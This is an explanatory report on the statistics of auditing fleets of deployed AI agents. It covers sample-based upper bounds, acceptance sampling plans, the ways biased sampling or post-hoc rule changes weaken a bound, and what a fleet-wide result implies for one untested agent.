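# Inferring the properties of individual AI systems from fleet-wide audits

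## Fleets, audits and four kinds of claim

A fleet-wide audit of AI systems checks many deployed systems against one set of criteria. The auditor usually tests only some of the systems and draws a conclusion about all of them, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 3% of this company's AI agents fail the test". (An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions.) Someone who depends on one particular agent needs to know whether that agent will fail. Moving from the fleet to a single member is a problem of statistical inference that is older than AI. Factories have long accepted or rejected whole shipments based on a sample, and doctors consider how common a disease is when they interpret a patient's test result.

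Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. That definition fits a single system, but auditors turn to fleets mostly because there are too many agents to review individually. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, a product announcement, reports more than 500,000 agents inside the company. At one hour per agent, reviewing them all once would occupy about 250 people for a year. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) describes manual review at this scale as impractical, and reports that Microsoft uses automated rules to decide which agents need attention. Auditors can also reduce the work by testing a sample, which lets them calculate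 how far the result might be off.

Deployed systems need auditing even if the underlying model was tested before release. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that models are parts of larger pipelines, users and data change, and many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment. They propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that deployed systems break a stated constraint.

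### What counts as one system

The fleet is the full set of deployed AI systems within the audit's scope. What counts as one member is less obvious. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen. One could count models, running copies, conversations, or groups of copies that work together. Because they are concerned with legal responsibility, they want to count by shared goals, which nobody can yet observe reliably. An auditor's task is easier, because the unit only has to be something the auditor can list, select and test, and has to include whatever might change the result.

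Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, similarly describe an agent as a model together with a harness, which is the software that runs the loop, carries out tool calls and manages the model's context. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, is stricter. He applies an audit to one frozen configuration of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, and if any of these changes, the old result no longer carries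 over automatically.

A system is a model together with its own prompts, tools, memory and settings. Two agents that share a model but have different instructions are two systems. A run is one execution of a test task by one system. Identical copies are harder to classify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "instance" for a running agent with its own context, and treats each instance of the same specification as a distinct entity. It seems sensible for an audit to do the same when copies keep separate memories and can diverge. Copies that start from the same setup, do one job and shut down are easier to treat as several runs of one system.

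The evidence is mixed on how much configuration matters beyond the choice of model. If only the model mattered, a company with 1,000 agents built on three models could test just those three. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, compared eleven models across the same set of harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in how often runs failed a safety criterion, and the choice of harness for 4.7%. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness could more than quadruple the success rate of attacks on agents using the same model, and it also changed which model was safest. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 pairings of harness and model and found no harness that was safest with all five models.

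This may be because the harness matters more when someone is trying to subvert the agent than when it is doing ordinary work. Two agents in a real company also differ in more than their harnesses. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the information an agent received about its task affected its scores more than the size of the model did, though they were scoring scientific work, not safety. Counting separately configured agents as separate systems is therefore prudent, but agents on the same model may well fail together.

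### What "3% fail" can mean

A failing system is one that has the property the audit is meant to detect, whether or not a test shows it. The failing share is the fraction of systems in the fleet that are failing. Published failure figures often measure something other than this share.

Suppose a company runs a test 100 times on each of its 1,000 agents, and 3% of the 100,000 runs fail. This could happen because 30 agents fail every time and the other 970 never do, or because every agent fails three times in a hundred. The percentage is the same, but most users have a sound agent in the first case and nobody does in the second. If "3% fail" refers to systems, it means that 30 of the 1,000 agents are failing systems. If the company counts its four models instead, the figure cannot be 3%, because a single failing model makes it 25%, and that model might underlie ten agents or six hundred.

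*ShellBench* shows how wide the gap can be in real data. Of its 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed a safety criterion. Even the best model failed in 9.4% of its runs, so 100% of the models had at least one failed run. The choice of criterion also matters. Of the 8,340 runs that failed on safety, 2,589 passed every correctness check, so an auditor who looked only at the finished work would have passed nearly a third of the unsafe runs.

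The failing share also gives every system equal weight. At Microsoft, an agent called Cowork had 58,000 active users, according to Redmond Channel Partner, but it counts the same as an agent that nobody uses. A fleet with a low failing share can therefore still cause a lot of harm if the few failing systems are heavily used.

### A fleet of 1,000 agents

The running example is a company with 1,000 separately configured agents. An auditor picks 100 of them at random and tests each one once, and none fails.

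Until it discusses repeated runs, this report treats each agent as either failing or not failing and assumes the test reveals which. Real agents can behave differently from run to run. When Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of 432 configurations five times per task, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports many tasks on which an agent did no damage in eight runs, but at 95% confidence that result is still consistent with damage in up to 36.9% of runs.

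"At random" here means that every possible set of 100 agents had the same chance of selection. In practice, the auditor numbers the agents from 1 to 1,000 and uses a random number generator to choose 100. Nothing about an agent, such as its age, its popularity or the diligence of its owner, then affects its chance of being in the sample, so the 100 are informative about the other 900. Agents volunteered by their owners would not be a suitable sample, because owners may volunteer the ones they trust.

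The procedure needs a complete list, and many organisations do not have one. Dubai Future Foundation and IBM's *AI in Motion* (2026) puts the share of organisations with a complete AI inventory at 18%. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. IBM sells products for this problem, so the figures call for some caution, but public bodies have similar trouble. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 "use cases" at US federal agencies, a rise of 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives nearly the same total but a rise of 69%, and notes that agencies report their own entries, some of which lack the identifiers needed to follow them over time. The number of use cases may also differ from the number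 of systems, since one use case may involve several agents. An agent missing from the list cannot be selected, so a clean sample provides no evidence about it.

### Confidence level and probability

A clean sample does not show that the fleet is clean. If exactly one of the 1,000 agents were failing, a random draw of 100 would miss it nine times in ten. With ten failing agents, the draw would miss all of them about 35% of the time, and with 30, about 4%. The auditor therefore chooses a threshold, commonly 5%, and rules out every failing share that would produce a clean sample less often than that. The largest share not ruled out is the upper bound, which here is slightly under 3%.

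The 95% in "with 95% confidence" is the confidence level, and it describes the method. If auditors used this method repeatedly, on any fleets, the bound would be too low in at most 5% of audits. Cen and Alur similarly treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor's threshold corresponds to an error rate. deVadoss applies the same idea to certificates, requiring that a deployment whose true failure rate is at or above the permitted limit have no more than a fixed chance, such as 5%, of getting one.

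The 95% is the minimum share of audits in which the method gives a true statement, not the probability that at most 3% of these particular agents fail. Suppose every fleet from a careless supplier has 40 failing agents in every 1,000. If an auditor checks 1,000 of these fleets, 13 or 14 will pass by luck, and each time the auditor will wrongly announce that at most 3% fail. This is consistent with the 95% guarantee, because fewer than 5% of all the audits lead to a false announcement. But for anyone holding a clean report on one of this supplier's fleets, the probability that the announcement is true is zero.

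The probability that a particular agent fails depends on what one knows about it. Someone who knows that agent 417, which was not in the sample, runs on an outdated model can reasonably give it a higher probability of failing than someone who knows only its number, but the 95% confidence level is the same for both. Neither that 95% nor the 97% left after subtracting the bound from 100% is by itself the probability that agent 417 passes.

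### Four claims

People draw at least four different conclusions from a clean audit, and these are easy to confuse because all of them sound like "the agents are fine". In rising order of strength:

1. The failing share is below a bound. The audit supports this directly, at the stated confidence level.
2. A system picked at random probably passes. The bound alone does not give this, because the bound may be wrong and the confidence level is not the probability that it is right for this fleet; the usual bridge is exchangeability, the assumption that the order and labels of the systems make no difference to one's probabilities about them.
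3. This named system probably passes. The bound alone does not give this, because what one knows about the named system may place it in a group that fails much more often than the fleet as a whole.
4. Every system passes. The bound alone does not give this, because a failing share of just under 3% still leaves room for more than two dozen failing agents.

A fleet can meet its bound even when a named system and every other system in its group fail. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents can make payments, agent 417 is one of them, and all ten fail. The failing share is 1%, well under the bound, and the audit had about a one-in-three chance of drawing none of the ten. deVadoss calculates how many tests it takes to close such a gap for a single deployment that meets many kinds of situation, and the same arithmetic applies to groups within a fleet. If a group makes up 1% of the fleet, an auditor who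 samples from the whole fleet needs about a hundred times as many tests to give a guarantee for that group as one who samples only from the group. Testing all ten payment agents directly would take ten tests.

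## Bounding the share of a fleet that fails

An auditor arrives at an upper bound, such as the one of slightly under 3% in the running example, in five steps:

1. List every system in the fleet.
2. Write down the sample size, what counts as a failure and the confidence level. If the audit is to end in a verdict, also write down the largest number of failures that still earns a pass.
3. Draw the sample at random from the list.
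4. Test every system in the sample and keep every result, including tests that crash or time out.
5. Compute the upper bound from the number of failures.

The formulas for step 5 hold only if the auditor has carried out the first four steps properly and the test does not misjudge any system.

### No failures in the sample

Suppose a share p of a very large fleet is failing. One randomly drawn system passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. With an error level α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, the largest share not ruled out solves (1 − p)^n = α, which gives

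upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 100 clean tests at 95% confidence, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or 2.95%.

At 95% confidence, the upper bound after n clean tests is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) shows that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 1 − e^(−3/n), and for large n that is close to 3/n. The rule always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact calculation, which is the safe direction. For 100 tests it gives 3%, and for ten tests it gives 30%, where the exact figure is 25.9%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for samples above 30. It was written for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole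 operations.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require the rule of three when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. The review notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After a trial of 300 patients, for example, the upper limit is 1% even for a reaction that affects one patient in a million. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the data, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate.

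Some people prefer to assume that the next test would have failed, which gives an estimate of 1/(n + 1) after n clean tests, or about 1% after 100. Scholz calculates that, as an upper bound, this estimate has a confidence level of only about 63%.

The formula can also be used to plan an audit. To get a bound of p from a clean sample, the auditor needs at least ln α / ln(1 − p) tests. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply this to a chemotherapy drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients are also given a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. For a large fleet at 95% confidence, a bound of 5% takes 59 clean tests, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. Lowering the bound tenfold takes roughly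 ten times as many tests, and if even one test fails, the sample no longer supports the planned bound.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes an AI evaluation protocol, uses the same formula in a section headed "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". None of the 20 components it checked triggered a false alarm, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, within the 20% tolerance the protocol had set in advance. Splitting the same data by operating regime gives no false alarms in 54 observations and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper presents this figure as descriptive only. Fifty-four observations of the same 20 components are weaker evidence than observations of 54 different ones.

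### Some failures in the sample

When k of the n systems fail, the reasoning stays the same, except that the auditor now asks how likely it was to see k failures or fewer. The upper bound is the value of p that solves

P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(k failures) = α,

where P(i failures) = C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i systems out of n. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. For other values there is usually no neat solution, but a spreadsheet can compute it. Scholz gives the Excel function: BETAINV(1 − α, k + 1, n − k).

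One failure in a sample of 100 raises the bound from 2.95% to 4.66%, and two raise it to 6.16%. Larger samples narrow the gap between the observed share and the bound. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), a paper on when a simpler model can safely stand in for a complex one, lists bounds at 90% confidence. When 10% of the sample fails, the bound is 17.8% for a sample of 50, 15.0% for 100 and 13.3% for 200.

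The usual "plus or minus" margin of error is unsuitable here because its width depends on the observed share. With no failures in 100 tests, it gives 0% plus or minus 0%. *Confidence intervals*, from a handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends exact limits when failures or samples are few. Software often supplies a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% error between its two ends. With no failures in 100 tests, the upper end of that interval can be 3.62%, while the one-sided bound is 2.95%. Both figures are correct, but an auditor comparing two reports should check which kind each one uses.

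Clopper–Pearson is conservative, meaning that its actual confidence level is at least the stated one and often higher. Some statisticians prefer shorter intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but Scholz prefers Clopper–Pearson for rare and undesirable events. It can still give tighter bounds than other methods that guarantee their confidence level. In a simulation with a true rate of 10% and 200 observations, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found an average bound of 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson and 18.7% for Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula that doesn't use the fact that each result is either a pass or a fail.

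The binomial formula behind these bounds assumes that tests are independent and equally likely to fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses Clopper–Pearson to certify control policies learned by trial and error, meets this condition by drawing a new random starting state and new random disturbances for every run. A fleet audit meets it mostly by drawing agents at random. If each agent is either failing or not, the bound holds even if the failing agents share a cause, provided the auditor draws agents individually rather than in groups.

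### A fleet of limited size

The formulas so far are for an infinite fleet. In a fleet of 1,000, each agent that passes shrinks the untested group, so any failing agents make up a larger share of it. A clean sample is therefore slightly stronger evidence than the binomial formula implies.

If D of N systems are failing, the probability that a random sample of n contains exactly i of them is

C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n).

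This is the hypergeometric distribution. The auditor adds the terms from i = 0 to i = k and finds the largest D at which the sum is at least α. In the running example, a fleet with 28 failing agents produces a clean sample with probability 5.01%, and a fleet with 29 does so with probability 4.50%. The auditor can rule out 29 but not 28, so the upper bound is 28 of 1,000, or 2.8%.

| Failures among 100 tested | 95% upper bound, very large fleet | 95% upper bound, fleet of 1,000 |
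|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 28 agents |
| 1 | 4.66% | 44 agents |
| 2 | 6.16% | 59 agents |
| 3 | 7.57% | 73 agents |

The counts in the last column include the failing systems already found. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides a method and free software for the two-sided version, which also puts a lower limit on the number of failing systems.

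When the sample is a tenth of the fleet or less, the two formulas nearly agree, and after a clean sample the binomial bound is too high rather than too low. The difference matters when the auditor tests a large part of the fleet. To bound the failing share at 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean tests in a very large fleet, but about 240 in a fleet of 1,000. If all 1,000 agents are tested and pass, the binomial bound is still 0.3%, or about three agents, even though the auditor knows that none failed.

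Even in that last case, the binomial bound is useful to a company that keeps building agents and wants to know how often its process produces a failing one. The 1,000 existing agents are then a sample of the process's output, and 0.3% is the right bound on the failure rate of future agents, as long as the process stays the same and each new agent's outcome is independent of the others.

### Accepting or rejecting a fleet

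Acceptance sampling uses the count of failures directly to decide whether to use the fleet, which a bound alone does not settle. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the statisticians Dodge and Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets during the Second World War. The military could not test every bullet, because that would have left none to ship, but testing none would have risked malfunctions in battle.

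In the simplest plan, the inspector tests n items from a shipment and accepts the shipment if at most c fail. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the two quality levels needed to choose n and c. The acceptable quality level is the failing share that the producer and customer treat as the baseline requirement, and a shipment at or below it should have a high chance of acceptance. The lot tolerance percent defective is a failing share so high that the customer wants a shipment at that level to have very little chance of acceptance.

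Each side bears a risk. The producer's risk is the probability that the inspector rejects a shipment whose failing share equals the acceptable quality level. The consumer's risk is the probability that the inspector accepts one whose share equals the lot tolerance. For an AI fleet, the operator is in the producer's place, and the people who depend on the agents are in the consumer's. (The error level α of an upper bound corresponds to the consumer's risk, though quality-control texts usually call that β and reserve α for the producer's risk.)

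Grubbs (1949), in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*, set out the design problem in a form still in use: find the smallest sample size n, and the matching number of allowed failures c, that accept 95% of shipments at the good quality level and reject 90% at the bad one. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes this as two equations, one for each level, which a computer solves by trial and error. The operating characteristic (OC) curve shows the probability of acceptance for every possible true share of failures. To draw it, one fixes c and calculates the probability of at most c failures at each share, using the same sum as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

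*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, works through a plan that fits the running example. For a shipment of 1,000 items, the inspector tests 134 and accepts the shipment if at most three fail. A shipment with 1% failing has a 96.6% chance of acceptance, and one with 5% failing has a 7.8% chance. The chapter also gives a two-stage plan with almost the same protection. The inspector first tests 88 items, accepts if at most one fails, and rejects if four or more fail. If two or three fail, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts if the total number of failures is at most four. Very good and very bad shipments usually need only the first 88 tests. The second stage is legitimate because the inspector sets its conditions in advance and includes it in the risk calculation.

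### A plan with 400 tests

deVadoss uses a stricter plan for his certificates. The threshold is a failure rate of 5%, the error level is 0.025, and there are 400 tests. deVadoss has the auditor certify only if the Clopper–Pearson bound is at or below the threshold, which works out to accepting 11 failures or fewer. His plan concerns one deployment tested in 400 situations, but the arithmetic is the same for 400 systems drawn from a very large fleet and tested once each.

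The table shows the chance of acceptance at several true failure shares. For comparison, the last column shows the chance under a plan that requires 72 tests and allows no failures, with the same error level.

| True failing share | 400 tests, up to 11 failures | 72 tests, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 48.5% |
| 2% | 89.0% | 23.3% |
| 3% | 46.0% | 11.2% |
| 4% | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
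| 6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Both plans protect users against a fleet at the 5% threshold, but an operator whose true share is 1% almost always passes the longer audit and fails the shorter one about half the time. The extra 328 tests therefore mainly benefit operators of good fleets. Even with 400 tests, a fleet needs a true share of about 1.7% or less, well below the 5% threshold, to have a 95% chance of passing.

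In a fleet of only 1,000, a sample of 400 covers two fifths of the agents, and the curve is steeper. The chance of accepting a fleet with 20 failing agents rises to about 95%, and with 50 failing agents it falls below 1%.

"Accepted" means that the sample had at most 11 failures, so the upper bound on the failing share, at 97.5% confidence, is no more than 5%. It does not mean that the share is zero or even small. An accepted fleet may have had 11 failures in its sample, with a bound of about 4.9%, or none, with a bound of 0.9%. The verdict alone leaves out this difference, and NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is designed to decide about a shipment, not to estimate its quality. An auditor can easily publish the count as well. "Rejected" is also weak evidence that a fleet is over the limit, because a fleet with a true share of 3% is well under the limit but still fails this audit more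 often than not.

Like the bound, acceptance can hide a high failure rate in one part of a deployment's work. deVadoss describes a deployment that fails 15% of the time in one kind of situation, which makes up 1% of its work, and 2% of the time in all others. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, and its chance of acceptance is 85%. With 1,600 tests, the chance is practically 100%, because additional tests only make the auditor surer that the overall rate is below 5%.

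### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the zero-failure bound to audit AI research agents. Suppose an agent runs a series of experiments and then produces a good result. It might have reached the same result from its starting information alone, in which case the experiments added nothing. The paper's Discovery Certification Protocol tests this by giving fresh agents the same model, tools and starting information, but no access to the experiments, and counting each attempt as one episode. If any episode matches the original result, the claim that the experiments contributed to it fails. If none does, the auditor computes an upper bound on the probability that a new episode would match it.

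The protocol's main examples require this bound to be at most 5% at an error level of 0.01. The planning formula gives ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 = 89.8, so the auditor needs 90 clean episodes. Ning and colleagues ran 96 in each of these audits, found no matches and obtained a bound of 4.68%. At the usual error level of 0.05, 59 episodes would have been enough. They used 0.01 because each audit contains seven statistical checks, and their error levels must add up to at most 0.05.

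A sample of 96 episodes can easily miss a rare event. If the true probability of a match were 1%, such a sample would contain no matches 38% of the time. This is consistent with the certificate, which only gives an upper bound of 5% on that probability.

The bound here applies to runs of one specified setup, so it limits a failure rate rather than the share of a fleet that fails, but the formula is the same. The protocol is also a good model for the other steps of an audit. The auditor registers the number of episodes and the rules before starting, and records every attempt, including timeouts and invalid outputs. The auditor also uses separate control runs to check that the agents can work in the test environment, since a broken environment would also produce no matches. In one audit, the researchers changed how they classified timeouts, published the result under both the old and new rules,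 and reached the same conclusion with each.

### What breaks the bound

A non-random sample can make the stated confidence meaningless. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents are failing. A random sample of 100 would include no failing agents less than once in 200 audits. But if the auditor asks for volunteers, and the owners of failing agents are a fifth as likely to come forward as other owners, the sample will include none about a third of the time. Each time, the auditor will report that at most 2.8% of the fleet is failing, when the true share is 5%. Operators who deliberately steer the sample can make the bound even more misleading. A larger sample does not help, because it narrows the bound around the wrong value. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly notes that more observations of a language model reduce sampling error but do not correct an unrepresentative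 picture of how people use the model, a biased judge or a false assumption of independence.

A stale list has a similar effect, and in this case its size can be calculated. Suppose the list of 1,000 agents is three months old and the company has since added 200. A clean sample of 100 shows that at most 28 of the listed agents are failing, but all 200 new ones could be. The bound for the full fleet of 1,200 is therefore 228 agents, or 19%. The auditor can update the list before drawing the sample, or state the list's date and limit the claim to the agents listed.

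Agents that have been retired since the list was made cause less trouble, because the auditor can replace them with further random draws from the list. But if an agent is still running and cannot complete the test, the reason may be the fault the auditor is looking for. If three of 100 agents time out and the auditor drops them, 97 clean results give a bound of 3.0%. If the auditor counts them as failures, the bound is 7.6%. The 7.6% bound is the safe one unless the rules written beforehand specify otherwise.

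The same gap appears when an auditor changes the pass rule after seeing the results. With two failures in 100 tests, the bound is 6.2%. If the auditor then decides that both failures were borderline and counts them as passes, the bound drops to 2.95%, though the agents have not changed.

It is harder to spot when an auditor chooses among several criteria after seeing the results. Suppose an auditor checks 100 agents against ten unrelated criteria and reports only one with no failures. If 29 of the 1,000 agents fail each criterion, the chance of a clean sample is 4.5% for any one criterion, but 37% for at least one of the ten. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of criteria. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* applies it when choosing among several thresholds. With ten criteria, the error level for each falls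 from 0.05 to 0.005, and the bound for a clean sample of 100 rises from 2.95% to 5.2%.

Repeating the whole audit until the fleet passes is another way of choosing afterwards. deVadoss simulated deployments that each went through 24 audits in a row. In each audit, there was a 30% chance that the true failure rate was exactly at the threshold, in which case the deployment should not pass. When the auditor used the same 5% error level in every audit, 23% of the deployments received at least one false certificate. Halving the error level at each new audit cut this to 1%, but it also reduced the share of audits of acceptable deployments that led to a certificate from 94% to 21%. With a third scheme, which restores some of the error allowance after each certificate, that share was 92%. But this scheme limits only the proportion of certificates that are false, and 34% of the deployments received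 at least one false certificate.

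## What the share implies for an untested system

After the clean sample of 100 in the running example, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 28 of the 1,000 agents are failing. Any failing agents must be among the 900 untested ones, so the failing share of that group is at most 28 in 900, or 3.1%. Someone about to rely on one of the 900 must also draw a conclusion about that particular agent. Wheeler (2014), in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, describes any judgement of a lot from a sample as an extrapolation from measured items to unmeasured ones, and says most courses leave out extrapolation because it is so complex.

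The inference is simple if the untested agent is also picked at random. If 28 of the 900 agents are failing, a random draw has a 3.1% chance of picking a failing one. But people rarely get their agents at random. The user of agent 417 can apply the group's figure to it only if they judge that nothing they know distinguishes it from the rest.

### Exchangeability

This judgement is formally called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the agents' labels would change none of one's probabilities. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) explains the idea with coin tosses. If the tosses are exchangeable, all sequences of four heads and three tails are equally probable. Someone who thought the coin was wearing down and landing heads more often over time would not consider the tosses exchangeable.

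Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, and it allows earlier tosses to change the probability someone assigns to the next one. If they treat the tosses as independent, with a fixed probability of heads, then seeing 75 heads in the first 100 cannot change their probability for the next toss. If they assume only exchangeability, they can start near 50% and move towards 75%.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who regards an endless series of tosses as exchangeable must also believe that the fraction of heads will settle at some value p. If they learned p, they would treat the tosses as independent, each with probability p of heads. Likewise, an auditor who regards the agents as exchangeable reasons as if there were a single unknown failing share. Each test result is evidence about that share and, through it, about an untested agent.

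A simpler version of the result holds exactly for a finite fleet of 1,000. For a given number of failing agents, every way of assigning them to the 1,000 labels is equally probable. The probability that an untested agent is failing is therefore the expected number of failing agents among the 900 untested agents, divided by 900.

The agents do not have to be alike. Dawid gives the example of students who differ in ability but whose exam results are exchangeable for an examiner who cannot tell the strong students from the weak. Once the examiner learns that a student, Karl, is particularly bright, the overall failure rate is no longer the right probability that Karl will fail. Learning that agent 417 runs on an outdated model would have the same effect.

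### The rule of succession

To get a probability from 100 clean tests, one also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities one gave to the possible failing shares before the audit. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, used a uniform prior, which makes every share from 0 to 1 equally probable. Averaging (1 − p)^n, the probability of n clean tests, over all values of p gives

P(n passes) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

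In the same way, the probability of n + 1 passes is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next agent passes once n have passed:

P(next passes) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 clean tests, the next agent fails with probability 1/102, or about 0.98%. If k of n agents had failed, the next would fail with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the failure rate after adding two imaginary agents to the sample, one failing and one sound.

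Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, applies Laplace's rule to deliveries of car parts. The rule puts the chance that a supplier's next delivery will be perfect at 1/2 before the first delivery, 2/3 after one perfect delivery and 99.9% after a thousand. Using the supplier's past success rate instead would put the chance at 100% for any perfect record, even one that is one delivery long.

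The probability that all 900 untested agents pass comes from applying the rule 900 times, adding one more pass to the record each time:

(101/102) × (102/103) × … × (1,000/1,001) = 101/1,001.

Each numerator in the product cancels the denominator before it, which leaves a probability of about 10% that none of the 900 untested agents is failing. The expected number of failing agents among them is 900/102, or 8.8. An auditor can therefore be 99% sure that any given untested agent would pass and still be 90% sure that at least one of the 900 is failing.

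Counting within the finite fleet gives the same result. Suppose each possible number of failing agents, from 0 to N, is equally probable beforehand. Adding up the hypergeometric probability of a clean sample, C(N − D, n)/C(N, n), over every number D of failing agents gives (N + 1)/(n + 1), and the fleet with no failing agents contributes exactly 1 to that sum. The probability that the whole fleet is sound after a clean sample is therefore

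P(no failing agents) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

Baudin takes a more general formula from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which also covers records that include some failures.

With this uniform prior, the probability that at most 28 of the 1,000 agents are failing is 95.6%, so reading the bound's "95% confidence" as "95% probability" is nearly right. With a different prior, that reading can be badly wrong, as it is for the careless supplier whose fleets all have 40 failing agents.

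### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior makes a failing share between 90% and 100% as probable as one between 0% and 10%, so few operators would choose it if they thought about it. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to shares near 0 and near 1. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and it changes the rule of succession to (k + ½)/(n + 1). After 100 clean tests, the next agent fails with probability 1/202, about half of Laplace's figure.

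The table adds two other priors. One is for an auditor who expects about 1% of agents to be failing and gives that expectation the weight of 100 earlier tests (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99). The other assigns a 50% probability to no agent failing and spreads the rest equally over every number of failing agents from 1 to 1,000.

| Prior | Next untested agent fails | All 900 untested agents pass |
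|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.98% | 10.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0.50% | 31.7% |
| About 1% failing, with the weight of 100 tests | 0.50% | 18.1% |
| Even odds that no agent is failing | 0.01% | 99.1% |

The evidence is the same in every row. All four priors put the next agent's probability of failing below 1%, which is low enough for many purposes. The probability that all 900 untested agents pass ranges from 10% to 99%, so it depends mostly on what the auditor believed beforehand. A fleet with three failing agents would also produce a clean sample of 100 73% of the time, so a clean sample is only weak evidence against such a fleet.

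A weaker claim does not require a prior. In any fleet of 1,000, whatever its failing share, the chance that 100 randomly chosen agents pass and the next one fails is below 0.4%. But that figure is a share of all audits, including those that find a failure among the first 100 agents. A clean sample is rare in the careless supplier's fleets, and when one occurs, the next agent still fails with probability 40/900, or 4.4%.

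### Mood's theorem

So far, tests have been informative because the failing share was uncertain. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood considered a process whose rate is known. Suppose each of N systems independently has a known probability p of being a failing one, and an auditor draws n of them at random. Then the number of failing systems in the sample is independent of the number among the rest.

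The auditor chooses the sample without knowing which systems are failing, so one can treat the choice as made first. The number of failing systems in the sample then depends only on the n chosen systems, and the number in the remainder depends only on the other N − n. The two counts are independent because the systems are independent of one another.

Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, gets there by the longer route of drawing a fleet from the process and then a sample from the fleet. In simplified form, the probability of r failing systems in the sample and s in the remainder is

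[C(N, r + s) × p^(r+s) × (1 − p)^(N−r−s)] × [C(n, r) × C(N − n, s) / C(N, r + s)].

The first bracket is the probability that the fleet contains r + s failing systems, and the second is the probability that r of them land in the sample. C(N, r + s) cancels, and the rest separates into two binomial probabilities:

[C(n, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r)] × [C(N − n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(N−n−s)].

Only r appears in the first factor and only s in the second, so learning r does not change the probabilities for s.

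If each agent in the running example has a known 3% chance of failing, an average of 27 of the 900 untested agents are failing, whether the sample contained no failures or ten. A rule that accepts some fleets and rejects others then doesn't help in judging the untested agents. In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) similarly points out that when shipments are of equal quality, the accepted ones are no better than the rejected ones.

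Barnett was replying to a magazine article that had wrongly concluded from Mood's result that a sample contains no information about the lot. The sample is part of the lot, so testing it does provide some information. With a known rate of 3%, the auditor expects 30 failing agents in the fleet before the audit and 27 after a clean sample, only because the 100 sampled agents are now known to be sound. But if the auditor replaces every failing agent found with one that has passed the test, the only failing agents left are in the remainder, and the number found in the sample doesn't help estimate how many there are.

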